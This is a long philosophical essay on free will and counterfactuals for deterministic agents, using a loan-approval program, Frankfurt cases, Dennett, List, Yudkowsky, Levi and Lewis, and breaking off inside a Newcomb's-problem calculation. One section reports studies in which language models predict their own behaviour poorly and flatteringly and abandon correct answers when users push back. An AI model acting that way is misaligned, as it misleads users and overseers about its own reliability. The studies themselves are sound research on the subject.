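# Free will, choice and counterfactuals for deterministic AI agents

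## Free will and responsibility if every act is determined

Free will is the capacity to choose among different courses of action and to control which of them one takes. Philosophers have argued for centuries over whether anybody can have that capacity if earlier events fix later ones. This matters in practice because people usually hold each other responsible only for what they do freely. The problem is easy to see in a deterministic program, which returns the same output whenever its input, its stored state and its random seed (the number from which it generates its random-looking choices) are the same. If such an AI system turns down a loan application, it will do so every time it is run under identical conditions, which raises the question of whether it could have approved the loan.

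Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* defines it more strictly, as the thesis that a complete description of the world at one moment, plus a complete statement of the laws, entails every truth about later moments. Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists deny this. Christian List's *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025) cites a survey in which almost 60 percent of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists.

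The loan program's code, state and input determine its output even if there is real chance at the level of atoms, because chip designers go to great lengths to make a circuit do the same thing each time. So anyone who thinks determinism would rule out free will in people should think this program has none, whether or not the universe is deterministic.

### Two arguments for incompatibilism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) gives the main incompatibilist arguments in short form. One is about alternatives:

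1. Anyone who acts freely could have done otherwise.
2. If determinism is true, nobody can do anything other than what they actually do.
3. So nobody acts freely if determinism is true.

The other is about where an act comes from:

1. Anyone who acts freely is the ultimate source of the act.
2. If determinism is true, nobody is the ultimate source of any act, because conditions that existed before their birth were already enough to produce it.
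3. So nobody acts freely if determinism is true.

Carl Ginet in 1966, and Peter van Inwagen after him, used the Consequence Argument to defend the claim that a determined agent cannot do otherwise. The argument is that nobody has any power over the distant past or the laws of nature, or over the fact that these entail what happens tomorrow. If powerlessness over some facts extends to whatever follows from them, then nobody has any power over what happens tomorrow. This inference looks sound in ordinary cases. For example, a poker player with two pairs who cannot change his opponent's straight flush or the rules cannot change the fact that he has lost. David Lewis replied that a determined agent may be able to do something even though, if she did it, some actual law would not have held, and that this is a much weaker ability than the power to break a law.

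### "She would have if she had wanted to"

David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), thought the whole dispute came from confusion about the word "liberty". He held that it can only mean a power to act or not act according to what we will, so that we can move or stay still as we choose. Everyone who is not a prisoner in chains has this liberty. Its opposite is constraint, so an act can be free and still have causes. Hume even thought that blame requires causes, because we would have no reason to blame a person for an act that did not come from something lasting in their character. Likewise, connecting the loan program to a Geiger counter would make its decisions unpredictable but no more attributable to the program.

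G. E. Moore in 1912, and A. J. Ayer some decades later, turned this idea into an account of "could have" known as the conditional analysis. It holds that "she could have done otherwise" means "she would have done otherwise if she had chosen to". Moore's example was that he could have walked a mile in twenty minutes that morning but could not have run two miles in five, though he did neither. He would have walked the mile if he had chosen to, but he would not have managed the run even if he had chosen to. This difference remains if determinism is true, because determinism concerns what follows from the actual past, not what would have followed from a different one.

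An engineer can apply the analysis to the loan program by raising the value it puts on lending to new customers and rerunning the same application. If the program now approves the loan, approval was among the things it could have done in this sense. Handing out cash was not among them if the program isn't connected to a cash machine, because no change in what it values would make it do so.

The analysis seems to give the wrong answer in cases like Danielle's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. A psychological condition makes Danielle incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father, who does not know this, brings her a blond puppy and a black one and tells her to pick up whichever she pleases. She happily picks up the black one. If she had wanted to pick up the blond one, she would have done so, because her arms work and nobody is holding her back. The analysis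 therefore counts her as able to pick it up. But she could not have wanted to, so it seems she could not have done it. The conditional is true only because its "if" part describes a Danielle without her psychological condition. Roderick Chisholm and van Inwagen used examples of this kind, and the encyclopedia concludes that the analysis "failed decisively".

A careless programmer could build Danielle's problem into the loan program by capping the score of "approve" for one postcode so that it is never the highest. It would still be true that the program would have approved if approval had scored highest.

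Kadri Vihvelin, Michael Smith and Michael Fara try to improve on Moore's account by tying abilities to an agent's standing dispositions. In Vihvelin and Smith's version, we hold fixed whatever in the agent underlies the disposition, vary the circumstances, and check whether she acts differently across a decent range of them. Danielle fails this test with blond dogs, which is the correct result. For a program, the test means holding the code and weights fixed and varying the input, which is roughly what software testers already do. This is a better account of ability than Moore's, though it will not satisfy someone who wants a different output from the very same input, which no compatibilist offers.

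### Blame without alternatives

In 1969 Harry Frankfurt attacked the argument about alternatives at its other premise. His target was the principle that a person is morally responsible for an act only if she could have done otherwise, and his counterexample goes like this:

1. Jones decides, for reasons of his own, to shoot Smith.
2. Black also wants Jones to shoot Smith. He has secretly arranged to detect any sign that Jones will back out, and to make him shoot if the sign appears.
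3. Jones never wavers, and shoots.
4. Black does nothing.

Jones could not have avoided shooting Smith. He still seems fully to blame, because Black played no part in what Jones did or why.

Suppose a monitor checks the loan program's decisions, letting every refusal through and replacing any approval with a refusal. The program refuses an applicant on its own grounds, so the monitor never has to act. The applicant was bound to be refused, but the explanation for her refusal is how the program weighed her application, not the presence of the monitor. The program could still have drafted an approval, however, so it had an alternative of a sort. To remove that alternative too, the monitor would have to step in before there is a draft, based on an earlier sign in the program's internal state.

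Robert Kane and David Widerker based their objection on that earlier sign. Kane argued that if a choice is undetermined, the controller cannot tell which way it will go until the agent has made it. The Information Philosopher's *Dennett's Indeterminism Challenge* dates this argument to 1985. Widerker later put the point as a dilemma. If the sign guarantees the choice, the story assumes determinism, and no incompatibilist will agree that Jones is responsible. If the sign does not guarantee the choice, Jones could have given the sign and then chosen otherwise, so he still had an alternative.

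Alfred Mele and David Robb replied in 1998 with a case in which Black does not need a sign of what the man will decide. Black starts a process in the man's brain that will produce a certain decision at a set moment unless the man makes it by himself at that moment. The man does make it by himself, through deliberation that is not deterministic, and the decision is his own even though the process would otherwise have produced it. Philosophers still disagree about whether cases like this succeed, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neither side has clearly won.

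Only one half of Widerker's dilemma applies to the loan program, because a monitor can run an exact copy a second ahead, with the same seed, and predict the answer with certainty. The example therefore assumes determinism and cannot by itself persuade an incompatibilist. It may still support John Martin Fischer's narrower point, made in defence of Frankfurt, that if Jones is not responsible, the reason does not seem to be that Black closed off his alternatives. The reason would have to be something about where the act came from, which is the concern of the other incompatibilist argument.

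### Wanting to want

If an agent can act freely without having alternatives, something else must distinguish free acts from unfree ones. In a 1971 paper, Frankfurt explained the difference with a hierarchy of desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. The kind of second-order desire that matters most to Frankfurt is wanting a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves one to act.

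On Frankfurt's account, the unwilling addict craves the drug but also wants to abstain, and she wants to act on the desire to abstain. She acts on the craving instead, so she does not take the drug of her own free will. The willing addict is equally addicted but endorses her craving and wants to act on it. She takes the drug freely, although she could not have refrained. The wanton has desires, which may conflict, and does not care which of them prevails. Frankfurt counted very young children and all nonhuman animals with desires as wantons.

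The loan program looks like a wanton too, if it has desires at all. It ranks loans but has no preferences about how it ranks them. A system that could inspect the preferences it got from training, and endorse some of them over others, would be closer to the addicts.

### Preferences that somebody else chose

A developer who trains an AI may be able to choose both what it wants and what it wants to want. The AI could then satisfy Frankfurt's condition perfectly, simply because the developer arranged it. Would such an AI be free?

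Incompatibilists use such stories against compatibilism in general. The supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* describes the best-known one, Derk Pereboom's four-case argument of 2001. In each case, the agent commits a murder while meeting compatibilists' conditions for responsibility.

1. Manipulators steer the agent's brain electronically from moment to moment.
2. Manipulators program the agent long in advance and then leave the agent to live a seemingly normal life.
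3. Strict indoctrination through childhood and youth shapes the agent.
4. The agent grows up normally in a deterministic world.

Pereboom finds no difference between one case and the next that could matter to responsibility, so he concludes that if the agent with the electrodes is not responsible, neither is the agent with the normal upbringing.

Frankfurt accepted that manipulated agents can be free. He wrote that someone to whom a manipulator has given an entirely new character is "morally responsible for the choices and the conduct" that result from it. Circumstances we do not control shape all of us, and in Frankfurt's view it makes no difference whether nature or a manipulator arranged them.

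Other compatibilists think that an agent's history matters. Fischer and Mark Ravizza require an agent to have taken ownership of the mechanism behind her acts, by coming to see that her choices affect the world and that other people may fairly blame her for them. Mele takes no side between compatibilists and incompatibilists but has worked out a theory for each. He requires that the values an agent cannot shed did not come to her in a way that bypassed her ability to assess them. In his example, brainwashers turn Beth overnight into a near duplicate of another woman, Ann. The next day the two behave alike, but Beth does not seem free in the way that Ann is.

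For AI, these historical conditions give different results for retraining and training from scratch. Retraining that overwrites the values of a system already able to assess them looks much like what happened to Beth. Training from scratch does not, because no agent existed beforehand whose judgement could be bypassed. That might count in favour of the system's freedom, or it might only put the system in the position of Pereboom's agent who is programmed in advance. Pereboom can stipulate that this agent's program includes whatever history Fischer and Ravizza require.

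Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, proposes a condition for free self-modification in digital agents. An AI modifies itself freely if the change comes from its own higher-order goals and fits its "personality frame", the stable core of reasoning abilities, preferences and goals that guides it. Changes that programmers impose do not qualify. This condition separates growth from tampering once a frame exists, but it is less useful for judging how the first frame was formed, which is usually what people worry about with an AI.

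Frankfurt's answer is the easiest of these to apply to an AI, though it is probably the least appealing. In its favour, nobody picks their own starting point, and it is not obvious why a planned one should leave less freedom than an unplanned one. But a planner is a second party who may deserve blame. Fischer has moved some way towards Frankfurt's view. He grants that Pereboom's manipulated agents are morally responsible but denies that they are blameworthy.

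### Dennett on chess programs and HAL

In *Elbow Room* (1984), Daniel Dennett asked which kinds of free will are worth wanting. He did not think the power to do otherwise in exactly the same circumstances was one of them. When Martin Luther refused to renounce his criticism of the Church, he reportedly said that he could do no other, yet we still credit him with the decision.

In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), and in a paper with Christopher Taylor, Dennett argued that agents whose acts are determined often *can* do otherwise in the sense that matters. One example is two chess programs that play each other repeatedly on one computer, with a pseudo-random number generator to vary the play. The games differ, but if you switch the computer off and start again from cold, "exactly the same variegated series of games would spin out" (Taylor and Dennett, quoted in the Information Philosopher's *Who's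 Afraid of Indeterminism?*). Suppose one program lost a game without castling. Could it have castled?

Replaying the game exactly can't show whether the chess program could have castled, since it fails to castle in every replay. In *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?*, Taylor and Dennett (2010) hold that something could have happened if it does happen in at least one of a suitable set of possible worlds similar to ours. They apply this to the philosopher J. L. Austin, who missed a short putt and insisted that he could have holed it. The set must not be so wide that a hopeless golfer counts as able to hole the putt because he has had years of lessons in some of its worlds. But they see no good reason to limit the set to worlds identical to ours up to the putt.

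On this reading, if a different pseudo-random digit or a slightly longer search would have led the program to castle, then it could have castled. If its opponent's code has no castling routine, the opponent never could. Both programs are fully deterministic, and a programmer who wants to improve them needs to know the difference. (Eliezer Yudkowsky would later locate "could" in the program's own search through its options, where Taylor and Dennett compare similar worlds from outside.)

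Austin explicitly meant conditions as they precisely were, so an incompatibilist can object that this changes the subject. But it is not clear that anyone needs that precise sense. Coaches and programmers want to know what an agent does across a range of similar situations, and the exact situation will not recur.

A program needs more than the ability to castle to be fit for blame. *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?* (Dennett, 1997), republished as *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020), examines blame through HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In law, murder requires *mens rea*, a guilty mind, which can consist of purposes and beliefs without any capacity for remorse. Dennett thought that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had rudimentary beliefs and desires, and that it, rather than its designers, deserved the credit for beating Garry Kasparov in the first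 game of their 1996 match. But Deep Blue was still far from being responsible for its acts. A responsible machine needs higher-order intentionality, meaning beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires, and enough knowledge of human life to understand what it is doing to people. HAL, as the film presents him, seems to have both.

Dennett considers whether HAL might still be excused by insanity, brainwashing or duress, and the discussion of brainwashing bears directly on the manipulation argument. HAL's makers trained him for his mission. Dennett suggests that such training diminishes responsibility when it leaves an agent unable to think for itself, and that an agent thinks for itself if it still responds to new evidence and rational persuasion. He therefore gives more weight to what the agent can do now than to who shaped it. This test is more usable for AI than Mele's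 or Fischer's, though Pereboom would object that the murderers in his examples can pass it.

### List: deterministic code, open choices

List builds on Dennett but insists that a free agent must have alternatives. In List's view, Luther could have recanted, but he would have had to abandon his values, and he was not prepared to do that.

List sets three conditions for free will:

- **Intentional agency.** The system acts towards goals, on the strength of states such as beliefs and desires.
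- **Alternative possibilities.** It has more than one course of action open to it.
- **Causal control.** Its beliefs and goals make the difference to what it does. Without the relevant state it would not have acted as it did, and with that state it would have acted the same way in similar circumstances.

A deterministic program's exact state allows only one next step, but List argues that the program can still have alternatives at the level of agency. We can describe an AI system bit by bit, or as an agent with beliefs, goals and options. One agent-level state corresponds to many exact states, which need not all lead to the same act. For example, many patterns of bits could count as "weighing an applicant with a steady income and a thin credit history", and some may lead to approval and others to refusal. So more than one act is possible given only the agent-level state. List holds that free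 will requires this kind of possibility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two doubts about List's view. First, the agent has no power over the laws that connect the physical level to the level of agency, so a version of the Consequence Argument may apply again. Second, if the same beliefs and goals can lead to either act, depending on the underlying physical details, then which act the agent performs looks like a matter of luck. The second doubt seems more damaging for AI. List's view requires both openness and control, and the more often identical goals lead to both approval and refusal, the harder it is to maintain that the goals control the outcome.

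The account also risks attributing free will to too many systems. A simple chess computer considers every legal move and picks the one that scores best, which sounds like choice. List excludes it because we can explain it just as well without mentioning choice, as a machine that maps each position to the next by a fixed rule. Thermostats are excluded for the same reason. In List's view, we should attribute free will only where treating the system as a choosing agent gives a clearly better explanation. List concedes in a footnote that excluding the chess computer is open to challenge, because if we need its objective function to state the fixed rule, our explanation may still involve choice. Free will alone would not make an AI responsible for what it does, because responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thinking.

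Dennett was more relaxed about chess computers because of how he understood agency. Taking the intentional stance means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For Dennett, anything we can predict "usefully and voluminously" this way is by definition an intentional system. List objects that this makes agency depend too much on the observer. He treats the success of such explanations as evidence of a real capacity in the system, much as the success of theories that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

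The two views would lead to different conclusions if researchers found a simple mechanical explanation for an AI whose behavior they could previously explain only in terms of goals. Dennett could still call it an intentional system as long as the intentional stance kept predicting what it did. List would lose his main reason for thinking it an agent, and might have to conclude that it had never been one. List also allows that a system may qualify as an agent because it is too complex for anyone to practicably explain in other terms. This test is awkward for a realist because it depends partly on the skill of the people trying to explain the system.

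## Choice as a computation whose result the chooser does not yet know

Compatibilists try to answer the question of whether a determined agent can be free. In *Dissolving the Question* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes asking instead what goes on in a mind that finds this question so hard. He points out that a proof for or against free will would not explain why people feel free. He wants a description of the mental algorithm detailed enough to follow step by step and see where the feeling comes from. Saying that our ancestors did better if they believed in free will would not be enough. Even if that were true, it would explain why the belief spread, not how a brain produces it.

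### "I could" as a label in a search

Yudkowsky's own answer, in *Possibility and Could-ness*, starts from forward chaining, a simple planning method from the early days of AI. The planner builds up a collection of states it has found a way to reach, and it has a plan once the collection includes its goal. Suppose a cleaning robot with a low battery is in a hall. It can roll forward into the kitchen or left down the cellar stairs. From the kitchen it can roll forward into the pantry, where its charger is.

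1. The robot labels the hall "reachable", because it is already there.
2. It treats rolling forward and rolling left as things it can do, without asking whether it will do them. The kitchen and the cellar therefore get the label too.
3. The pantry gets the label because a further action leads there from the kitchen.
4. The robot compares the places it has labelled. The pantry has the charger and the fall into the cellar would wreck it, so it outputs "forward, forward".

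In Yudkowsky's view, "I could" is how the label feels to a mind that plans in roughly this way. If the robot could talk, it would be right to say that it could have gone to the cellar, because it knew of an action that led there. It would also be right to say that it could not have gone to the attic, if none of its actions leads upstairs. Both statements can be true even though a robot with this code, map and battery level rolls forward every time.

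The robot has to include the cellar in its search even though it won't go there, because it can learn that it won't only by working out what would happen if it did. So it has to reason about outputs that it will not give, and it can't tell which ones those are until it has finished. A programmer could replace the search with a table that stores "forward, forward", but then somebody must have compared the options while filling in the table.

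Planners also save effort by ruling states out. For example, a domino always covers one black and one white square of a chequered board, so a planner need not try to tile a board that has more black squares than white ones. Yudkowsky suspects that when people hear that the world is deterministic, they apply this "ruled out" label to every action except one. The label conflicts with the "reachable" labels that their planning has already attached, and the conflict feels like a deep problem about the universe. He thinks both labels are part of how the mind represents the world, just as a 50 percent chance of heads reflects our ignorance about a coin that has already landed.

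### The decision is part of the physics

Someone who accepts all this may still worry that physics settles what she will do before she decides. *Thou Art Physics* traces this worry to a mental picture in which "me" and "physics" are separate causes of the future, so that the more physics determines, the less I do. But a person is made of physical parts. Asking whether she or her atoms made a decision is like asking whether a hand or its fingers picked up a cup. Like Hume, Yudkowsky thinks that control requires regular causes, at least in the parts of the world that one controls. He calls this position "Requiredism" and argues that nobody could carry out a plan if actions had no predictable effects.

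*Timeless Control* argues that your choices determine the future even if it is "already" written. Suppose you switch on a lamp at 7:01. In a deterministic world, the early universe leads to the lamp being lit at 7:02 through your decision, and Yudkowsky argues that nobody could calculate the lamp's state from the early universe without calculating your decision along the way. If you had decided differently, the lamp would have stayed dark. You determine the future in this sense, but you don't change it, because the lamp at 7:02 was never in some other state first. People tend to picture determinism instead as a script that fixed your choice and the lamp's state separately, so that the lamp would come on whatever you chose.

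In *The Ultimate Source*, Yudkowsky addresses the incompatibilist argument that a free agent must be the ultimate source of her acts. He imagines a woman, taught by her parents to help people, who runs into a burning orphanage to save a toddler. Her upbringing and her decision both caused the rescue, and he sees no reason why an event should have only one true cause. To be the ultimate source, she would have to have created her own character without already having one, and he doesn't see how anyone could do that, even with time travel. He also denies that the real credit belongs to the superhero comics she read as a child, because their writers never imagined this fire or agonised over what to do about it, and so did not make the decision for her.

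This reply works for comics but may not work for an AI. A developer can run a model through the exact situation in advance and release only the version that acts as desired. Pereboom's manipulators could do the same. Yudkowsky's point about multiple causes would still imply that both the model and the developer helped cause the act, but it gives no guidance on how to divide the blame.

### Does the account survive Danielle?

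Yudkowsky insists that "I could" is short for "I could, if I wanted". This is the conditional analysis, which Danielle's case was supposed to have refuted. Danielle can't want to touch a blond dog, but her planner would still label the blond puppy reachable, so on Yudkowsky's account she could have picked it up.

Yudkowsky has a good defence if he is only explaining a feeling. Danielle doesn't notice anything stopping her, and she would probably tell her father that she could have taken either puppy. The theory predicts that she would feel this way, and it could be right about where the feeling comes from even if the feeling misleads her.

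But Yudkowsky goes further and treats the comparison of possible outputs as the proper meaning of "could". He also says that he has free will, suitably defined. He even accepts the consequence that makes Danielle's case awkward. In his own example, he holds that a man could jump off a cliff even though the man's constitution makes it physically impossible that he will choose to. This sounds fine for the man but wrong for Danielle, probably because we imagine the man would jump if enough lives depended on it, whereas nothing would get Danielle to touch the dog. Reachability can't explain the difference, because both options are labelled reachable. Reachability also misses the fault in the loan program with the capped postcode, which would label approval reachable and still never approve.

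Readers have complained that the posts restate an old position and argue against weak opponents. One commenter under *The Ultimate Source* wrote that nobody had ever doubted that people have this kind of control. Another, under *Thou Art Physics*, noted that Yudkowsky had not addressed the possibility that free will depends on real physical indeterminism, with nothing supernatural involved. These complaints are largely fair. The posts discuss the demand for an ultimate source, but they leave out the Consequence Argument and cases like Danielle's, both of which had been in the literature for decades.

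Yudkowsky can reply that *Dissolving the Question* explicitly set aside the task of arguing for compatibilism. He adds a psychological hypothesis to Hume and Moore. He offers no experiments to support it, but it predicts that people feel free only while they are unsure what they will do. Luther, who was sure what he would do, would then not have felt free, yet we give him credit anyway. So even if Yudkowsky is right about the feeling of freedom, that feeling is a poor guide to responsibility.

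### Drescher's choice machines

Gary Drescher, whose book *Good and Real* tries to reconcile a mechanical universe with consciousness and choice, has a similar view. In a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, he describes choosing as selecting an action according to how desirable the outcome would be if one took it. He calls a machine that does this a choice machine, and he thinks people are choice machines.

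Drescher's first example is an agent in a simulated world, with fruit on one side and a cliff on the other. The program fixes everything that happens. The agent never walks off the cliff because it works out what would happen if it did. He thinks the agent still chooses even though the outcome was fixed, just as a computer still adds up a list of numbers even though the total was fixed. An agent that gave up on choosing because it believed nothing could change would get less fruit.

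The stranger conclusion comes from an example about raising a hand:

1. Assume determinism, and say that a state of the whole universe has property P if the laws of physics lead from it to Drescher's right hand being up exactly a billion years later.
2. Suppose Drescher would like the universe to have had property P a billion years ago.
3. He raises his hand, and so the universe did have it. If he had kept his hand down, it would not have.

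Drescher has not changed the past or caused anything in it. Still, if he wanted the universe to have had P, it would be silly to keep his hand down on the grounds that he can't influence the past. He concludes that it can make sense to act for the sake of something the act does not cause.

This reverses the Consequence Argument. Drescher starts from the premise that we have a choice about our hands and concludes that we also have a choice about P, an odd fact about the past. Nobody has any reason to care about P itself, but similar facts can matter a great deal. In Newcomb's problem, for example, someone has already put money in a box or left it empty, based on a prediction of your choice.

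Drescher's argument depends on what "would be if" means, and he admits that he has no formal theory of it. He mentions David Lewis's and Judea Pearl's formal accounts but is not convinced that they are the right ones for making choices. His case rests on what he thinks a successful theory would have to imply. A commenter on the transcript objected to his calling the agent's acts inalterable. The commenter argued that a different act is incompatible with the laws and the earlier state together, but that this doesn't make the act impossible in itself. The commenter did not think that this objection damaged the main argument.

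### Can you predict a choice while you are making it?

Yudkowsky says that you can only decide by passing through a state in which you don't yet know what you will decide. The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn go further and claim that a deliberating agent can't assign her options any probabilities at all. Levi's slogan for this is that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), distinguishes this strong version of the claim from a weak one, in which the agent merely can't be certain which option she will take.

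Their main argument is about betting. A common way to measure someone's probability for an event is to find the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet on it. If she thinks $45 is a fair price for a bet that pays $100, her probability is 45 percent. Levi's argument applies this to an agent's own options. Suppose Maya is choosing between tea and coffee, and prefers tea:

1. Someone offers her a bet that pays $10 if she has tea. She decides about the bet and the drink together.
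2. She can take the bet and have the tea she wanted anyway, so she can't lose money at any price up to $10.
3. Her fair price is therefore the full $10, which means that her probability for tea is 100 percent and her probability for coffee is zero.
4. Levi holds that an option is not really available to an agent who is certain that she won't take it. So tea is Maya's only option.
5. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so the principles of rational choice would never have any bad options to exclude. Levi avoids this result by giving up the probabilities.

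Spohn argues that bets of this kind have no fair price. Suppose Maya would switch to coffee for a gain of more than $4. A bet on coffee that costs $10 and pays $15 would gain her $5, so she would take it and drink coffee. A bet that costs $4 and pays $6 has the same ratio of price to payout, but she would turn it down because it would gain her only $2. Her willingness to bet depends on the size of the gain, not on the odds, so we can't infer a probability from it.

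Rabinowicz objects that Levi has shown only that Maya would accept tea and the bet as a package. A driver behind a slow lorry may be keen to swerve and accelerate, but he should not accelerate if he is unsure he will swerve. Likewise, if Maya has any doubt that she will have tea, she should not pay $10 for a chance of getting $10 back. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, replies that there is no room for such doubt, because having tea while holding the bet is by assumption one of the options under her control.

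Rabinowicz accepts that a deliberating agent has no proper betting rate for her own options. He concludes that betting rates are sometimes a bad measure of probability, because being offered a bet on an act can change how likely she is to do it. This seems right. Before assessing an application, a loan program could calculate from its past decisions that it approves 87 percent of similar applications, and it would not have to discard that figure to make the assessment.

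Levi would object to this less than his slogan suggests. In his reply he grants that agents can coherently have such probabilities, so long as they don't use them to calculate the expected value of their options. But he thinks the probabilities are "a useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation. Rabinowicz thinks they can be useful. For example, an agent can save time by giving little thought to an unattractive option that she is very unlikely to take.

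Amanda Askell's *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) lists James Joyce and Alan Hájek among those who think that a deliberating agent can assign probabilities to the acts she is choosing between. Joyce argued in 2002 that beliefs about one's own decisions are self-fulfilling, which would explain why they seem peculiar. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), argues that Levi and Spohn's thesis that she cannot assign them would leave gaps in a rational person's probabilities every time she deliberated. This would threaten basic parts of probability theory, such as the usual formula for the probability of an outcome given an act, which divides by the probability of the act. Katia Vavova replied in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) that Hájek had not considered the most plausible version of the thesis. Liu and Price, in *Heart of DARCness*, defend what they see as its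 valid core and blame some of the dispute on terminology, which fits with how much Levi conceded.

### A machine that defies predictions

Even if an agent can predict her own choice, she may not be able to use the prediction. The philosopher Jenann Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, explores this with an imaginary box that has a red light and a green light. If you feed it the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and vice versa. The box is deterministic, and a bystander who sees which prediction you fed it can tell exactly what it will do. But if you have to feed it your own prediction, you will always be wrong, however much you know and however fast your computer is, because the box makes any prediction it receives false.

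So a system can be perfectly predictable to an observer that doesn't share its predictions with the system, and still defeat any prediction it receives. The monitor that runs a copy of the loan program a second ahead is such an observer. But if the monitor sends its prediction to the program, the program has an input that the copy didn't have, and the prediction may no longer hold.

Ismael thinks making a decision is like the box in reverse. If you ask a machine, "What answer are you about to display?", whatever it displays will be correct, so it can choose an answer for its effects. Likewise, whatever you decide, you can't be wrong that you decided it. Evidence about what you will do therefore doesn't constrain your decision the way evidence about the weather constrains a forecast.

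This explains the feeling of freedom differently from Yudkowsky's account, in which the planner feels free because it has not finished computing. Ismael argues that a shortcut for simulating your decision in advance would not remove your freedom, because you would know the result and could act against it. But that depends on having a reason to act against it. The cleaning robot has no such reason, so it would go to its charger even if someone told it beforehand that it would.

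### How well language models predict themselves

Researchers can now test whether AI systems predict their own behaviour correctly. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested 12 model configurations from six labs on nine evaluations, which covered behaviour such as abandoning a correct answer when a user pushes back. They compared how often each model showed each behaviour in different situations with the model's own predictions. When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions were nearly useless, with an average correlation of 0.04. The correlation rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions.

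When Blandfort and Pawar asked the models the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28. Other models' answers about *themselves* predicted a model's behaviour at 0.35, better than its own answers did. The models seem to have been describing how AI assistants tend to behave, though their predictions about themselves were more flattering than those about AI agents in general.

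*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) gives examples of simple mistakes models make when predicting their own behavior. GPT-5.5 correctly answered 623 to a school arithmetic problem, but answered 622 in nine out of ten trials when the researchers added a short misleading statement. When they showed it both versions and asked whether the change would affect its answer, it said no. In a coding task, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92 percent probability that its code would call one of a list of built-in functions, but the code did so in one out of five samples.

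The models failed because they didn't know much about themselves in particular, which is a different cause from the one that interests Levi and Ismael. They were not in the middle of choosing, and nobody fed their predictions back to them to see if they would defy them. Anyone with a copy of the model could have found the right answers by running it on the test questions.

Training improves models' predictions of their own behaviour, but it may not give them any special insight into themselves. Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise overall scores in three families of open models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a test of whether such gains come from a model's access to its own internal states. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted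 itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier studies with conflicting results. In one, models trained to predict themselves did better than other models trained to predict them. Other researchers argued that models are generally better at predicting models that resemble them, and that a model predicts itself best only because nothing resembles it more closely.

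## What would happen if a determined agent acted otherwise

Drescher's argument about his raised hand depends on what would be true if a determined agent acted otherwise. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains the difficulty in *Decision-making under determinism*. If the past and the laws together settle what an agent does, we can't keep both fixed and suppose that she does something else. We have to change a law, the past or, on the strangest proposal, a mathematical fact about her decision procedure. Which one we change matters in practice, because agents decide by comparing what would happen under each option.

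### Lewis's small miracle

David Lewis held that if a determined agent had acted otherwise, the laws of nature would have been different. On his theory, "if she had raised her hand, the auctioneer would have seen it" is true if the auctioneer sees it in the possible worlds most like ours in which she raises her hand. Those worlds match ours exactly until shortly before the act. Then something tiny happens that our laws rule out, such as a few extra neurons firing. Lewis called this a small miracle. Afterwards, everything follows our laws again.

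In *Local Miracle Compatibilism*, Helen Beebee (2003) considers someone who stays at her desk, and asks what would have happened if she had been at the pub ten minutes later. In one possible world, she vanishes from her desk at the last moment and reappears in the pub doorway. That world shares our past for longer, but it needs an enormous miracle. In another, she suddenly wants a beer after five minutes and walks to the pub. This world is closer to ours because a small miracle in a few neurons is enough to start her walking.

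A programmer can do something similar with the loan program by pausing it just before it compares its scores, flipping a bit in memory so that "approve" scores higher, and letting it continue.

In "Are We Free to Break the Laws?" (1981), Lewis answered the Consequence Argument by arguing that a determined agent can do otherwise without having the power to break a law, and he used small miracles to support this answer. Breaking a law would mean doing something that itself violates a law or causes a violation, such as throwing a stone faster than light, and Lewis thought nobody can do this. But if a determined agent had raised the hand she kept down, a small miracle would have happened first, and raising her hand would not have been the miracle or have caused it.

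Beebee objects that the miracle might be something the agent does. Suppose a bidder at an auction decides not to raise her hand. In the closest world where she raises it, the small miracle could be her decision to raise it. Deciding is an act, so if she was able to make that decision, she was able to do something that would itself have broken a law.

Lewis could reply that the divergence could have happened in many ways, so there is no particular miracle that would definitely have occurred. But he conceded that in a world of discrete processes one miracle might clearly be the smallest, and Beebee argues that this miracle might be the decision. A digital computer is close to such a world. The smallest change that gets the loan applicant approved may be one flipped bit in the variable that stores the program's decision.

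Beebee thinks Lewis needs two incompatible views of laws. If laws only summarise what happens, it is unclear why acts in particular could never break them. If laws constrain what happens, it is unclear how the bidder could have raised her hand. A compatibilist who wants to keep the ability to do otherwise should therefore accept that determined agents can do things that would break laws. These acts are as ordinary as deciding to bid, even though the claim sounds like one about magical powers.

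### Newcomb's problem

Lewis's way of keeping the past fixed is also the usual basis for causal decision theory (CDT), the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Its main rival is evidential decision theory (EDT), the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. The two conflict in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use a version with a predictor who has been right 99 percent of the time:

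1. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box if she expects the agent to take only that box. Otherwise she leaves it empty.
2. She leaves. The agent sees the opaque box and a transparent one containing $1,000.
3. The agent takes either the opaque box alone or both boxes.

An EDT agent treats her choice as evidence about the prediction:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
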